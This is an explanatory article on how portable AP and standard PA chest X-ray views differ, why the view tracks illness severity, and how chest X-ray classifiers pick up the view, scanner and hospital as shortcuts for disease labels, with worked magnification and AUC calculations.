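# Portable AP and standard PA chest films: how X-ray classifiers read the view as a sign of severe illness

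## How AP and PA films are made, and which patients get them

To make a chest X-ray, a tube sends X-rays through the chest to a flat detector on the other side. The image is dark where the rays met mostly air, as in healthy lung, and pale where bone, heart or fluid stopped them. A frontal film has one of two views, depending on the direction of the beam. In a posteroanterior (PA) film, the beam enters through the back and leaves through the front. In an anteroposterior (AP) film, it enters through the front and leaves through the back. Radiologists display both as though the patient were facing them, so a lay reader would not immediately notice the difference.

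Hospitals choose the view largely by whether the patient can stand. People who walk into the X-ray department usually get a PA film, and people confined to bed get an AP film. The view is therefore a severity proxy, a feature that tends to go with being sicker but is not the disease itself. This matters for programs that score chest films for disease, because many of them learn from hospital archives that contain both views.

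### Beam, machine and posture

The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* describes the ordinary adult examination as a standing PA film and a side-on (lateral) film, both taken at full inspiration (while the patient holds a deep breath). For the PA film, the patient faces the detector with the chest against it, and the tube of a fixed unit is behind the patient, at least 72 inches (183 cm) from the detector. For adults who cannot stand, or who might fall, the standard allows a sitting AP film instead. Staff can slide a thin detector between a patient's back and the mattress but cannot put an X-ray tube there, so the tube has to go in front.

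If the patient cannot leave the ward, a radiographer wheels a mobile machine to the bedside and takes a portable film. "Portable" describes the machine, "AP" the view and "supine" the posture (lying on the back), though people often use the terms interchangeably. Nearly all portable films are AP, but an AP film can also come from a fixed unit with the patient sitting in front of it. The distances below come from the American College of Radiology's standards for ordinary and portable films.

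| Film | Beam enters | Machine | Posture | Tube to detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PA | Back | Fixed | Standing | 72 in or more |
| Erect AP | Front | Fixed or mobile | Sitting upright | 72 in on a fixed unit; 40 to 72 in on a mobile one, the longer the better |
| Semi-upright AP | Front | Usually mobile | Propped up in bed | 40 in or more |
| Supine AP | Front | Fixed or mobile | Flat on the back | 40 in or more |

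Tube distance varies in practice. Radiologica's *Mobile CXR*, a protocol for bedside films, calls for the patient to sit in bed with the tube about 180 cm away, the same distance as for a standing film. *Serum LDH*, a study of children with Covid-19, reports 100 cm for AP films on a mobile machine and 180 cm for PA films.

Datasets differ in how much of this information they preserve. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) contains more than 160,000 images from a hospital in Alicante and keeps erect AP and supine AP films as separate classes. The view had to be pieced together from free text in several fields of the image files, and a neural network assigned a view to the 20,367 images that had none recorded. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) used films from an emergency department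 in Seoul, where every PA film came from one fixed unit with the patient upright and every AP film came from a portable scanner with the patient supine. Data like these cannot separate the effect of beam direction from that of machine or posture, because all three always change together.

### Which patients get a bedside film

The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* lists the indications for a portable film. They include critical illness or an unstable condition, life-support devices, a condition that rules out the trip to the radiology department, and symptoms after chest surgery or major trauma. The list also covers checks for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) straight after a procedure, and films during an operation, which have less to do with how ill the patient was beforehand. According to Radiopaedia's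 *Chest supine view*, the supine film, taken with the patient lying face up, is generally for people too unwell to stand, leave the bed or sit.

*The hanging chin sign as a mortality predictor in geriatric patients* (Huijgens, van Baardewijk and Keijsers, 2022) covers 396 patients aged 65 or over who were admitted to a Dutch hospital's geriatric ward through the emergency department. An AP film was taken in 288 of them (73%). The odds of dying in hospital (deaths divided by survivors) were 4.33 times as high for patients with an AP film as for those with a PA film, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.68 to 11.17. The published totals fit 50 deaths among the 288 AP patients (17%) and 5 among the 108 PA patients (5%). The odds ratio fell to 3.34 for death within 30 days, 2.17 within 90 days and 1.62 over the whole follow-up, which averaged 300 days. This decline would be expected if the view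 mainly reflects how ill a patient is on the day of the film.

The interval is wide because so few PA patients died, and the study covers a single ward. Huijgens and colleagues also did not adjust for other patient characteristics. They argued that an AP film reflects frailty and illness, so adjusting for those would remove the cause of the association. That is reasonable for predicting death, but patients with clear chests also get AP films if they cannot stand safely, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from acute disease and how much from long-standing frailty.

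How well the AP view works as a proxy for severe illness must also depend on which patients are imaged. In the Seoul sample of emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms (mean age 62), only 60 of 249 films (24%) were AP. On the Dutch ward, AP was the usual view, so an AP film did less to set a patient apart.

### What differs in the image

*Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać, 2021) gives three reasons why the heart looks larger on an AP film. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so it is further from the detector in the AP position. The X-ray tube is usually closer to the patient. A sick patient often cannot take or hold a full breath, which makes the chest measure narrower. Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the rib cage,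 and consider a ratio above 0.50 abnormal on a PA film.

The bones also appear in different places on AP and PA films. Pereira, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Chest Radiograph Projection Bias in Deep Classification Models*, describe the shoulder blades as lying over the lungs on AP films and clear of them on PA films. The collarbones sit above the lungs on AP films and cross the tops of them on PA films. The front ribs are clearer on AP films, and the back ribs are clearer on PA films. These differences are large and regular. People with no training in radiology can see them, and networks can learn to recognise the view from the image.

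Breathing and positioning also affect the film. *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* gives the rule of thumb that at least ten back ribs should be visible through the lung when the patient has taken a good breath. AP films are often taken without a full breath, and Radiopaedia's *Chest x ray* adds that the patient is more likely to be rotated and to have skin folds that show up in the picture. Posture also changes how the same disease looks. Bustos and colleagues give the example of fluid around the lung, which pools at the bottom and curves up the chest wall when the patient is standing, but spreads out and casts a haze over that whole side when the patient is lying down.

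Portable films often show breathing tubes, chest drains and catheters, since checking their position is one of the reasons for taking the films. The American College of Radiology recommends 120 to 150 kilovolts for a standing PA film, with a grid or air gap to reduce scattered radiation, but 70 to 100 kilovolts for an adult portable film without a grid. This difference changes the image's contrast. *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* reports that makers keep the shielding of portable detectors thin to save weight, and that at high exposures the detector's electronics can also leave a trace by reflecting radiation back into the image.

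The American College of Radiology wants each ordinary chest film permanently marked with details including the facility and the patient's position, and Huijgens and colleagues could determine view and posture from the film itself or its report. A word such as PORTABLE or SUPINE in the corner is part of the image, so the classifier receives it unless someone crops or masks it.

### The magnification, worked through

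X-rays fan out from a small spot in the tube, so a shadow grows on its way to the detector, much as the shadow of a hand on a wall grows when the hand moves towards the lamp. The University of Missouri System's *Radiographic Distances*, a radiography textbook chapter, gives the formula:

magnification = (tube-to-detector distance) ÷ (tube-to-object distance)

It also gives the customary distances, 72 inches for chest films and 40 inches for patients lying on the X-ray table. The depth of the heart varies from person to person, so this example uses an assumed chest 10 inches thick, with the widest part of the heart 4 inches from the front surface and 6 inches from the back.

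- Standing PA film at 72 inches: the heart is 4 inches from the detector, so the magnification is 72 ÷ 68 = 1.06.
- Supine AP film at 40 inches: the heart is 6 inches from the detector, so the magnification is 40 ÷ 34 = 1.18.

A heart 5 inches wide would measure 5.3 inches on the PA film and 5.9 inches on the AP film, about 11% more. Other published figures are close. How Radiology Works' *Magnification and Blurring Effects for Radiographers and Radiologic Technologists* gives a magnification factor of 1.06 for a chest film with the tube 180 cm from the detector and the object 10 cm in front of it. Washington State University's *X ray* gives a magnification of up to 20% for portable films.

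Most of the difference comes from the shorter distance. An AP film taken at 72 inches would magnify the same heart by a factor of 72 ÷ 66 = 1.09, close to the PA value. A portable film that follows the 180 cm protocol therefore enlarges the heart much less than one taken from 40 inches.

The cardiothoracic ratio changes less between the two views than the heart's width does, because the rib cage is magnified too. If the cage is widest halfway through the chest, its magnification is 1.07 on the PA film and 1.14 on the AP film. A patient with a true ratio of 0.49 would then have a measured ratio of 0.48 on the PA film and just over 0.50 on the AP film. The difference in magnification alone can put a borderline patient above the cut-off for an enlarged heart, and a shallow breath also raises the ratio. Truszkiewicz and colleagues review a proposal by Kabala and Wilde to raise the cut-off for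 AP films to 0.55.

### How a classifier learns from labelled films

An image classifier for chest films is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that turns the pixels of a film into a score between 0 and 1 for each disease. Pereira and colleagues trained theirs in a typical way, using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal films from 30,805 patients. Its makers had used text-processing software to extract 14 disease labels from radiologists' reports. Pereira and colleagues split the films into five parts, keeping each patient's films in a single part, then trained on four parts and tested on the fifth.

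During training the network scores a small batch of films, here 32, and a formula called the loss compares the scores with the labels. For a score *s*, the usual loss is −log(*s*) if the film carries the label and −log(1 − *s*) if it does not. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the disease label is present and 2.30 when it is absent. The training procedure then changes the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch. Pereira and colleagues went through the training films eight times.

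The loss doesn't refer to lungs, so the model can lower it using any pattern of pixels that predicts the label. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the model is meant to detect. Training tends to favour shortcuts that are easier to learn than the disease.

In the Dutch data, the base rate of the label "died in hospital" (the share of films that carry it) was 14% for the whole ward, 17% for AP films and 5% for PA films. A network that could detect only the view would reach its lowest loss by scoring every AP film 0.17 and every PA film 0.05. This shortcut would give it a lower loss than scoring every film 0.14.

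### Turning scores into decisions

To act on a score, a hospital needs a threshold above which the software flags the film. Sensitivity is the share of diseased films that it flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free films that it leaves unflagged. The commercial tool in the study by Hong and colleagues gives a confidence score from 0 to 100% and by default marks findings that score 15% or more. On its own, it correctly flagged 84.6% of the 162 films with a significant abnormality and left 70.1% of the 87 others unflagged. A higher threshold would flag fewer films, so sensitivity could not rise and specificity could not fall.

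The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen film without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A rule that never examines the lungs can earn credit on all three measures. The view-only guess calls every AP film positive and every PA film negative. On the Dutch ward, it would have flagged 50 of the 55 patients who died in hospital (91% sensitivity) but cleared only 103 of the 341 survivors (30% specificity), with an AUC of 0.61. This is a poor test, but it is better than chance.

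The view of a chest film carries information about the patient's condition, apart from how the lungs look. Many disease labels are also more common on AP films than on PA films, so a classifier that detects the view can lower its loss by giving all AP films higher scores. It may then score a patient with clear lungs and an AP film above the threshold, and a patient with a small pneumonia who was well enough to stand for a PA film below it.

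A classifier can use the view legitimately. Bustos and colleagues note that radiologists identify the view before they read anything else, so that they do not mistake a magnified heart for an enlarged one. A network that used the view to discount magnification would be making the same correction. The view becomes a problem when it adds directly to the disease score. Such a model may be right most of the time in a hospital with the same mix of patients as the training data, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, but it will probably fail where view and disease are not linked. In an intensive care unit, for example, almost everyone gets an AP film, so the view cannot help distinguish one patient from another.

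## How often disease labels appear on AP and PA films

Recognising the view helps a classifier only if some disease labels in its training data are more common on AP films than on PA films, or the reverse. Researchers can check this by counting the labels for each view, since the large public collections record both for every film. The counts also show how well a classifier could score from the view alone.

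### Label rates in ChestX-ray14

About 40% of the films in ChestX-ray14 are AP, so if a label had no connection with the view, about 60% of its films would be PA. Pereira and colleagues published the number of films with each label and the share of those films that are PA. That share is 12% for edema (excess fluid in the lung tissue) and 85% for hernia (part of an abdominal organ pushed up through the diaphragm).

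The PA shares below come from Pereira and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from their counts and the 40% overall AP share. The last column is the AUC from guessing each label by view alone.

| Label | PA share of films with the label | Base rate on AP films | Base rate on PA films | AUC of view-only guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 12% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 0.75 |
| Consolidation | 33% | 7.0% | 2.3% | 0.64 |
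| Pneumonia | 44% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.58 |
| Infiltration | 47% | 23.5% | 13.9% | 0.58 |
| Effusion | 49% | 15.0% | 9.8% | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 0.56 |
| Cardiomegaly | 56% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 0.52 |
| Pneumothorax | 64% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 0.48 |
| No finding | 65% | 47% | 58% | 0.45 |
| Fibrosis | 84% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.38 |
| Hernia | 85% | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.37 |

Edema is about eleven times as common on AP films as on PA films. Consolidation, where fluid, pus or cells fill the air spaces, is about three times as common, and pneumonia about twice. Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), effusion (fluid around the lung) and infiltration (a loose term for hazy shadowing) are also more common on AP films. Fibrosis (scarring), pleural thickening and hernia are more common on PA films, which make up 71% of the films labelled with pleural thickening. Many people live with scarring or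 a hernia for years and can stand for a film, which may be why these labels are more common on PA films, though Pereira and colleagues did not test that. The hernia comparison is the least certain, because only about 225 films carry the label.

Nearly half of the AP films carry the label "no finding", so an AP film is far from a sure sign of disease. But the label doesn't mean that the patient was well, because the labels in this collection leave out tubes and catheters, as Syeda-Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019) point out in *Building a Benchmark Dataset and Classifiers for Sentence-Level Findings*. They recruited more than 42 radiologists to describe 16,910 of its AP films again, and 30 of the 73 findings they kept concerned tubes and lines. A patient on a ventilator with clear lungs could therefore be labelled "no finding".

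The AP films also come from relatively few people. Syeda-Mahmood and colleagues count 44,812 AP films from 9,061 patients, an average of almost five each. The table gives base rates per film, so a patient who has a film every few days during weeks in intensive care counts many times.

### The view-only guess, worked through

In ChestX-ray14, 88% of films with the edema label are AP, compared with 39% of the rest. If one film with the label and one without it are picked at random, a guess based only on the view ranks the pair correctly when the edema film is AP and the other is PA, and ties when both have the same view.

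- Correct ranking: 0.88 × 0.61 = 0.54
- Ties: (0.88 × 0.39) + (0.12 × 0.61) = 0.42, which counts as 0.21
- AUC: 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75

With *a* as the AP share among films that carry the label and *b* as the AP share among the others, the sum simplifies to:

AUC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2

A classifier that used only the view would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.39) ÷ 2 = 0.745 for edema, 0.5 + (0.67 − 0.39) ÷ 2 = 0.64 for consolidation and 0.5 + (0.56 − 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.58 for pneumonia. The network that Pereira and colleagues trained reached 0.90, 0.81 and 0.77 for the same labels on AP and PA films together. An AUC of 0.75 for edema would therefore be poor for a network that uses the appearance of the lungs, although it is well above chance.

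A value below 0.5 is also useful to a classifier. The guess scores 0.37 for hernia because the label appears mostly on PA films, and reversing the rule gives 0.63. Since a network scores each disease separately, it can use the view to raise its edema score and lower its hernia score on the same AP film.

The AUC does not reflect how rare the labels are. A rule that predicts edema from the view alone would flag all 44,812 AP films, but only about 2,000 of them carry the label, so a hospital could not use it.

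### Odds ratios adjusted for age and sex

Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, tested whether differences in age and sex explain the gap. He analysed 112,104 films from ChestX-ray14 (67,299 PA and 44,805 AP). He gives the size of the whole collection as 120,120 films from 32,717 patients, while Pereira and colleagues report 112,120 films from 30,805 patients, but the number he analysed fits their figure. For each of five labels, he fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the odds of the label from view, age and sex. The odds ratio for view compares the odds of the label on AP and PA films from patients of the same age and sex.

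| Label | Adjusted odds ratio, AP against PA | 95% confidence interval | Unadjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 3.27 | 3.07 to 3.48 | 3.27 |
| Infiltration | 1.90 | 1.84 to 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Effusion | 1.66 | 1.60 to 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Atelectasis | 1.63 | 1.57 to 1.70 | 1.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 1.19 | 1.10 to 1.28 | 1.17 |

The unadjusted ratios in the last column come from the counts of Pereira and colleagues. They are almost the same as Yayan's adjusted ratios, so adjusting for age and sex changed very little. The two groups were already similar in both: AP patients averaged 46.2 years and were 58.5% male, while PA patients averaged 47.3 years and were 55.2% male. Yayan did not analyse edema, the label with the widest gap, but the counts of Pereira and colleagues give it an unadjusted odds ratio of about 11.5.

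The association also held within subgroups. For infiltration, the odds ratio was lowest among patients aged 50 to 69 (1.74) and highest among those under 30 (2.04). It was 1.99 for women and 1.83 for men. Adjusting for pixel spacing, a measure of image resolution, gave an odds ratio of 1.99.

The confidence intervals are too narrow, as Yayan acknowledges, because the regression treats repeated films of one patient as separate evidence. He writes that the patient identifiers needed to correct this were not consistently available, although Pereira and colleagues split the same collection by patient. As a rough guide, if five films of a patient held no more information than one, the intervals would be a little over twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. The interval for consolidation would then run from about 2.8 to 3.8, still far from 1, but the one for cardiomegaly would reach down to about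 1.0, the value for no difference.

Yayan warns against reading any of these ratios as an effect of the view. The collection doesn't record how ill the patients were or why they needed a film, and it doesn't separate supine from sitting patients, so the ratios mix the view's effect on the image with differences between the patients. He suggests that films of both views from the same patients could separate the two, but says the collection did not include such pairs.

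### CheXpert, where pneumonia leans the other way

CheXpert contains 224,316 films from 65,240 inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) found pneumonia labels on 2.1% of its AP films and 3.9% of its PA films. They had expected a higher rate on AP films, and concluded that the link between view and pneumonia may differ from one hospital to another.

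CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 hold very different patients. *Vision Transformer using Low-level Chest X-ray Feature Corpus for COVID-19 Diagnosis* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021) counts 161,427 AP and 29,420 PA films in CheXpert, so 85% are AP, compared with 40% in ChestX-ray14. In MIMIC-CXR, another large American collection, about half are AP by the count in *LaB-RAG* (2024), which uses one film per examination and chooses a PA film when there is one. According to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), 54% of ChestX-ray14 films are labeled "no finding" and 2% are labeled edema, compared with 11% and 27% in CheXpert.

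Most pneumonia labels in CheXpert are on AP films, despite the lower rate, because the dataset has many more AP films than PA films. Combining the rates from Janizek and colleagues with the view counts from Park and colleagues gives about 3,400 pneumonia labels on AP films and 1,150 on PA films, so 75% are AP. Of the films without the label, 85% are AP. Calling every AP film pneumonia therefore gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.85) ÷ 2 = 0.45, and calling every PA film pneumonia gives 0.55. Someone who looked only at the films with pneumonia would seem to see an association between the label and the AP view.

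The shortcut for pneumonia is therefore reversed between the two collections. A network trained on ChestX-ray14 can lower its loss by raising the pneumonia score on AP films, while one trained on CheXpert can do so by raising it on PA films. A network that learned either shortcut would be less accurate on films from the other hospital.

Janizek and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the method used to label CheXpert suggests a possible reason. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (*CheXpert*, 2019) wrote software that searches the summary of each radiology report for 14 findings. It marks each finding as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it. In the training set, 2.4% of examinations are marked positive for pneumonia and 8.3% uncertain. The rates from Janizek and colleagues also average 2.4% when weighted by the number of films, so they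 appear to count only the positive labels.

Radiologists may hedge more on AP films. A hazy patch at the bottom of the lung in a bedside patient could be pneumonia, collapsed lung or fluid, and a report that lists all of these would probably be labeled uncertain. A small difference in hedging would be enough to produce the reversal. If 8.6% of AP films and 6.8% of PA films had the uncertain label, positive and uncertain labels together would be equally common on the two views. Neither Janizek and colleagues nor Irvin and colleagues published a count of uncertain labels by view, so this remains a conjecture.

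Other explanations are also conjecture. Bedside films taken to check a tube or follow up an operation would lower the pneumonia rate among AP films. In CheXpert, 56% of examinations are positive for support devices, which fits this idea. A follow-up report that reads only "no change" would leave the pneumonia label blank, even in a patient who has it. Suspected pneumonia may also be one of the main reasons for taking films of people who can walk into the X-ray department.

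### Sicker patients, altered images and informed readers

A label may be more common on AP films because the patients are sicker, because the view changes what the radiologist sees, or because the radiologist knows where the film came from and reads it differently. Label counts combine all of these effects.

Pereira and colleagues attribute the higher rate of disease labels on AP films to differences in the patients. This explanation fits edema and consolidation well, since both can leave people short of breath and in bed. It is harder to reconcile with the pneumonia rates in CheXpert, unless the labels there are wrong.

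The view changes how some findings look. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, a review for intensive care doctors, warns that on a supine film, fluid around the lung is hard to tell from shadowing within it. Lying down also sends more blood to the tops of the lungs, which is normal on a supine AP film but would count as abnormal on a PA film. A reader who did not allow for posture could therefore report problems that are not there. The supine position can also hide disease, and the review lists pneumothorax among the findings that are hard to detect on these films. That could explain why pneumothorax is slightly less common on AP films in ChestX-ray14, though another possible reason is that many patients with pneumothorax can stand for a PA film.

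Magnification should affect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, more than any other label, but cardiomegaly has the smallest odds ratio of the five labels Yayan examined, at 1.19. He attributes the excess on AP films to magnification rather than truly larger hearts, but this cannot be determined from the data. Sicker patients probably also have more heart disease, which would raise the ratio further. The ratio may be low because radiologists mostly correct for the view when they judge heart size. It may also be low because many people with enlarged hearts are well enough to stand for a film.

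The effect of the reader's knowledge of the setting is harder to measure. The radiologist whose report supplied a label may have known the patient's ward, history and earlier films. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from images with labels from reports for about 650 examinations. Two people who labelled the images marked 91 and 129 of them as having no finding, while two who labelled the reports marked only 16 and 20. The image labellers marked consolidation in 10% to 17% of examinations, and the report labellers in 23% to 24%. Reports may contain knowledge that is not in the image, but they may also mention trivial findings that the image labellers ignored. The comparison does not separate AP from PA films.

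Labels made from the images alone can also be unreliable. In the same comparison, one image labeller marked cardiomegaly on 153 examinations and the other on 21. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and agreed with fewer than half of the pneumonia labels. Errors that are equally common on both views would generally make the gap between the views look smaller than it is, but errors that are more common on one view could widen the gap or create one where none exists. Yayan raises this second possibility for ChestX-ray14 because radiologists may report AP and PA examinations differently.

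### Where researchers measured severity

The labels in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert record whether a finding is present, not how severe it is. A trace of fluid and fluid filling half the chest both count as effusion. A higher rate of effusion on AP films therefore shows that more of those patients have the finding, but not that their disease is more severe. To show greater severity, researchers need outcomes, a graded score or at least a record of which ward each patient was in.

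In the Dutch study by Huijgens and colleagues, an AP film had an odds ratio of 4.33 for death in hospital, compared with 1.47 for arriving by ambulance and 1.46 for needing help with bathing or dressing. Neither of the last two could be distinguished from no effect. A high-risk result on a screening score for older emergency patients had an odds ratio of 1.19, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.37. The score's designers built it to predict outcomes at 90 days, so the comparison is a little unfair to it, but on this ward the choice of film still predicted death in hospital better than the score did. Huijgens and colleagues suggest that the radiographer's judgement may be part of the reason, since someone has to decide that a patient is too weak for a PA film.

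The link between AP films and intensive care rests mostly on hospital practice. According to the review for intensive care doctors, patients there rarely have a standard PA film, but the review does not count films by ward. In *Semi-quantitative visual assessment of chest radiography is associated with clinical outcomes*, reviewers scored how much of the lung was opaque on intensive care patients' admission films. Even small increases in the score were associated with higher mortality, a longer stay and more time on a ventilator. Nearly all of these patients would have had an AP film, so this is evidence about the lungs rather than the view.

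Park and colleagues trained separate AP and PA networks to diagnose Covid-19 but a single network to grade its severity on both views, because a patient may have films of both during follow-up. To grade severity, two radiologists divided the lungs of Covid-19 patients into six zones and scored each zone 1 if the disease was visible there and 0 if not, for a total of up to 6.

Their counts show how strongly the view can be associated with a diagnosis. At the three Korean hospitals that supplied external test films, 566 of 660 Covid-19 films (86%) were AP, against 187 of 678 films with other infections (28%) and 97 of 1,117 normal films (9%). If they had pooled these films for diagnosis, guessing from the view alone would have separated Covid-19 from everything else with an AUC of 0.85. The researchers selected the films for the study, so the shares are weak evidence of ordinary practice at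 these hospitals. Training a diagnostic network on each view separately keeps it from using this difference.

A severity network trained on pooled films could still use the view if AP films had higher scores, but Park and colleagues did not publish the scores by view. The hospital totals do not suggest a simple link. At Kyungpook National University Hospital, 27% of the Covid-19 films were PA, and 58% of the graded films had the maximum score of 6. At Yeungnam University Hospital, 3% were PA, and 30% had the maximum score. Patients and admission policies probably differed between the hospitals, so these totals cannot show whether view and score are related within a hospital.

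## Whether networks can read view, machine and department from the image

The label counts show how much a classifier could gain by knowing the view. But a classifier usually receives only the image, not the notes stored with it, so it can use the view only if it can infer it from the pixels. Researchers have tested whether networks can do this by training them to identify the view, the department or the hospital instead of a disease. They have also checked whether networks built for other purposes pick up the same information.

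### Networks trained to name the view

In *Deep Learning Method for Automated Classification of Anteroposterior and Posteroanterior Chest Radiographs*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2019) used ChestX-ray14 to develop a network that sorts frontal films into AP and PA. They wanted a way to check view labels, which researchers need when they combine films from several hospitals. Pereira and colleagues describe the network's accuracy as very high and give it as one reason for their own study.

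Janizek and colleagues trained a network on CheXpert to predict the view, and it reached an AUC of 1.0 on test films. But the training and test films all came from Stanford, where a network could do very well by recognising the local lettering on portable films.

An external test makes that explanation less likely. Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, trained a network on about 302,000 films from CheXpert and PadChest to label each film AP, PA or lateral. They then tested it on 87,510 films from an institution that had supplied no training data. It labelled 98.5% of them correctly, compared with 99.3% of test films from CheXpert and 99.0% from PadChest. The AUC at the outside institution was 1.00 for each view. Most of the roughly 1,300 errors there must have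 been between AP and PA, because the network almost never misjudged whether a film was lateral.

Before the test, two radiologists checked the view labels of the outside films and changed 3.3% of the labels that came from the image files. The network's labels therefore differed from the radiologists' about half as often as the institution's own records did. Deleting the view from a film's file would not stop a classifier from detecting it in the image. The same ability can also help find mislabelled films in an archive or reject films that a product was not designed to read.

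### Reading the department at Mount Sinai

Networks can also recover details that cannot be inferred from the view. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 42,396 frontal films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Of the 39,574 with a recorded machine type, 31,838 (80%) were portable. The department was known for 31,076 portable films, of which 28,841 came from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department.

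Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell inpatient films from emergency department films and tested it on patients it had not seen. It correctly classified all 5,805 inpatient films and all 449 emergency films. Every film was portable, and portable films are nearly all AP, so the view could hardly have helped the network.

Zech and colleagues later looked through the images and found how the network could tell inpatient films from emergency department films. The inpatient wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm films with the greyscale inverted, so that air appeared white, and these films also carried distinctive text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. Any one of these differences might have been enough. They did not repeat the test with the greyscale corrected and the text masked,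 so the result does not show whether a network could have separated the departments from subtler traces of the two machines.

Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Both rates are high partly because the labelling software counted a film as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. If the rates apply per film, about 94% of the portable films with pneumonia came from inpatient wards, compared with 92% of those without it. Predicting pneumonia from the department alone would then give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.94 − 0.92) ÷ 2 = 0.51, so the network's ability to identify the department perfectly would have barely helped it predict pneumonia.

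The hospital was a much more useful clue. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify where each film came from, and it was right for 99.98% of films from Mount Sinai, 99.95% from the National Institutes of Health (the source of ChestX-ray14) and 95.6% from a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films but only 1.2% of the National Institutes of Health films. Ranking the films from these two sources by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

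Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumonia classifier could learn to give portable films higher scores, but they did not train a network to tell portable films from films taken on a fixed unit.

### View in features built for other tasks

A network trained to identify the view learns to use anything in the image that reveals it. A disease classifier is trained for a different task, so whether it also encodes the view is a separate question. The classifier first reduces each film to a list of numbers, called features, and in its final step calculates the disease scores from them. Janizek and colleagues used a network design with 1,024 features.

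Janizek and colleagues first passed 10,000 randomly chosen chest films through a network trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then applied principal components analysis to the network's features, to find the directions in which the features vary most. AP and PA films fell in different parts of the resulting plot. Janizek and colleagues judged the separation by eye and gave no accuracy for it, but the plot suggests that the view is one of the largest visual differences between chest films. Zech and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own features, where the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did.

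Pereira and colleagues measured how well a network trained on disease labels separated the views. They trained a second, small classifier to predict the view from the network's features. Normally the added classifier's errors would also adjust those features, but the researchers blocked these adjustments so that only the 14 disease labels shaped the features.

The classifier predicted the view with an AUC of 0.993. Among the 14 disease labels, the highest AUC was 0.926, for emphysema, and the average was 0.846. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the view is easier to learn than any of the diseases, even from features that weren't trained to predict it.

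The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. View labels are mostly correct, but disease labels contain more mistakes, which lower the AUC of even a good disease classifier. It is also unclear how much of the view information came from disease training. Pereira and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, and Janizek and colleagues had found that such a network already separates the views. Disease training may have strengthened that information or left it in place. Either way, it was available to the part of the network that calculates the disease scores.

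More recent evidence comes from foundation models, which are networks trained on large image collections so that others can build classifiers on their features. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* examined 18 public ones, including models trained on photographs and on microscope slides. On 20,000 chest films from 79 American sites, a simple classifier using a model's features identified the scanner's maker, out of 15, for 85.7% of films, against 31.9% for always guessing the most common maker. It identified the institution, out of 37, for 46.6%, against 20.3% for always guessing the most common one. As at Mount Sinai, the maker can differ between wards, so a model that encodes it may also encode something about who the patients are.

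The study provides only indirect evidence on the view, because it compared how the models group films and did not test whether their features predict AP or PA. For each film, the researchers found the films that each model treated as most similar and counted the overlap between pairs of models. They then examined why this overlap was greater for some films than for others.

| Property of the film | Variation in agreement explained by it alone | Variation it adds to the other three |
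|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| View | 35.9% | 1.7% |
| Sex and age | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| The 14 findings | 10.4% | 0.7% |

The view on its own explained more than three times as much as the findings did. Most of that overlaps with the dataset, as expected when some collections are mainly AP films and others mainly PA films. Once the other properties were taken into account, the view and the findings both added very little. The models also agreed less on AP films, sharing 6.9% of the most similar films, compared with 10.2% for PA films. These figures show that the view affects how consistently models group films, but not how accurately anyone could read the view from a given model.

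### Why cropping off the markers is not enough

As a precaution, developers can crop or mask the edges of the film, where staff place the left or right marker and machines print text, but a network can find the same information elsewhere in the image. When Zech and colleagues mapped which parts of a film their network used to identify the hospital, the metal side markers were particularly influential.

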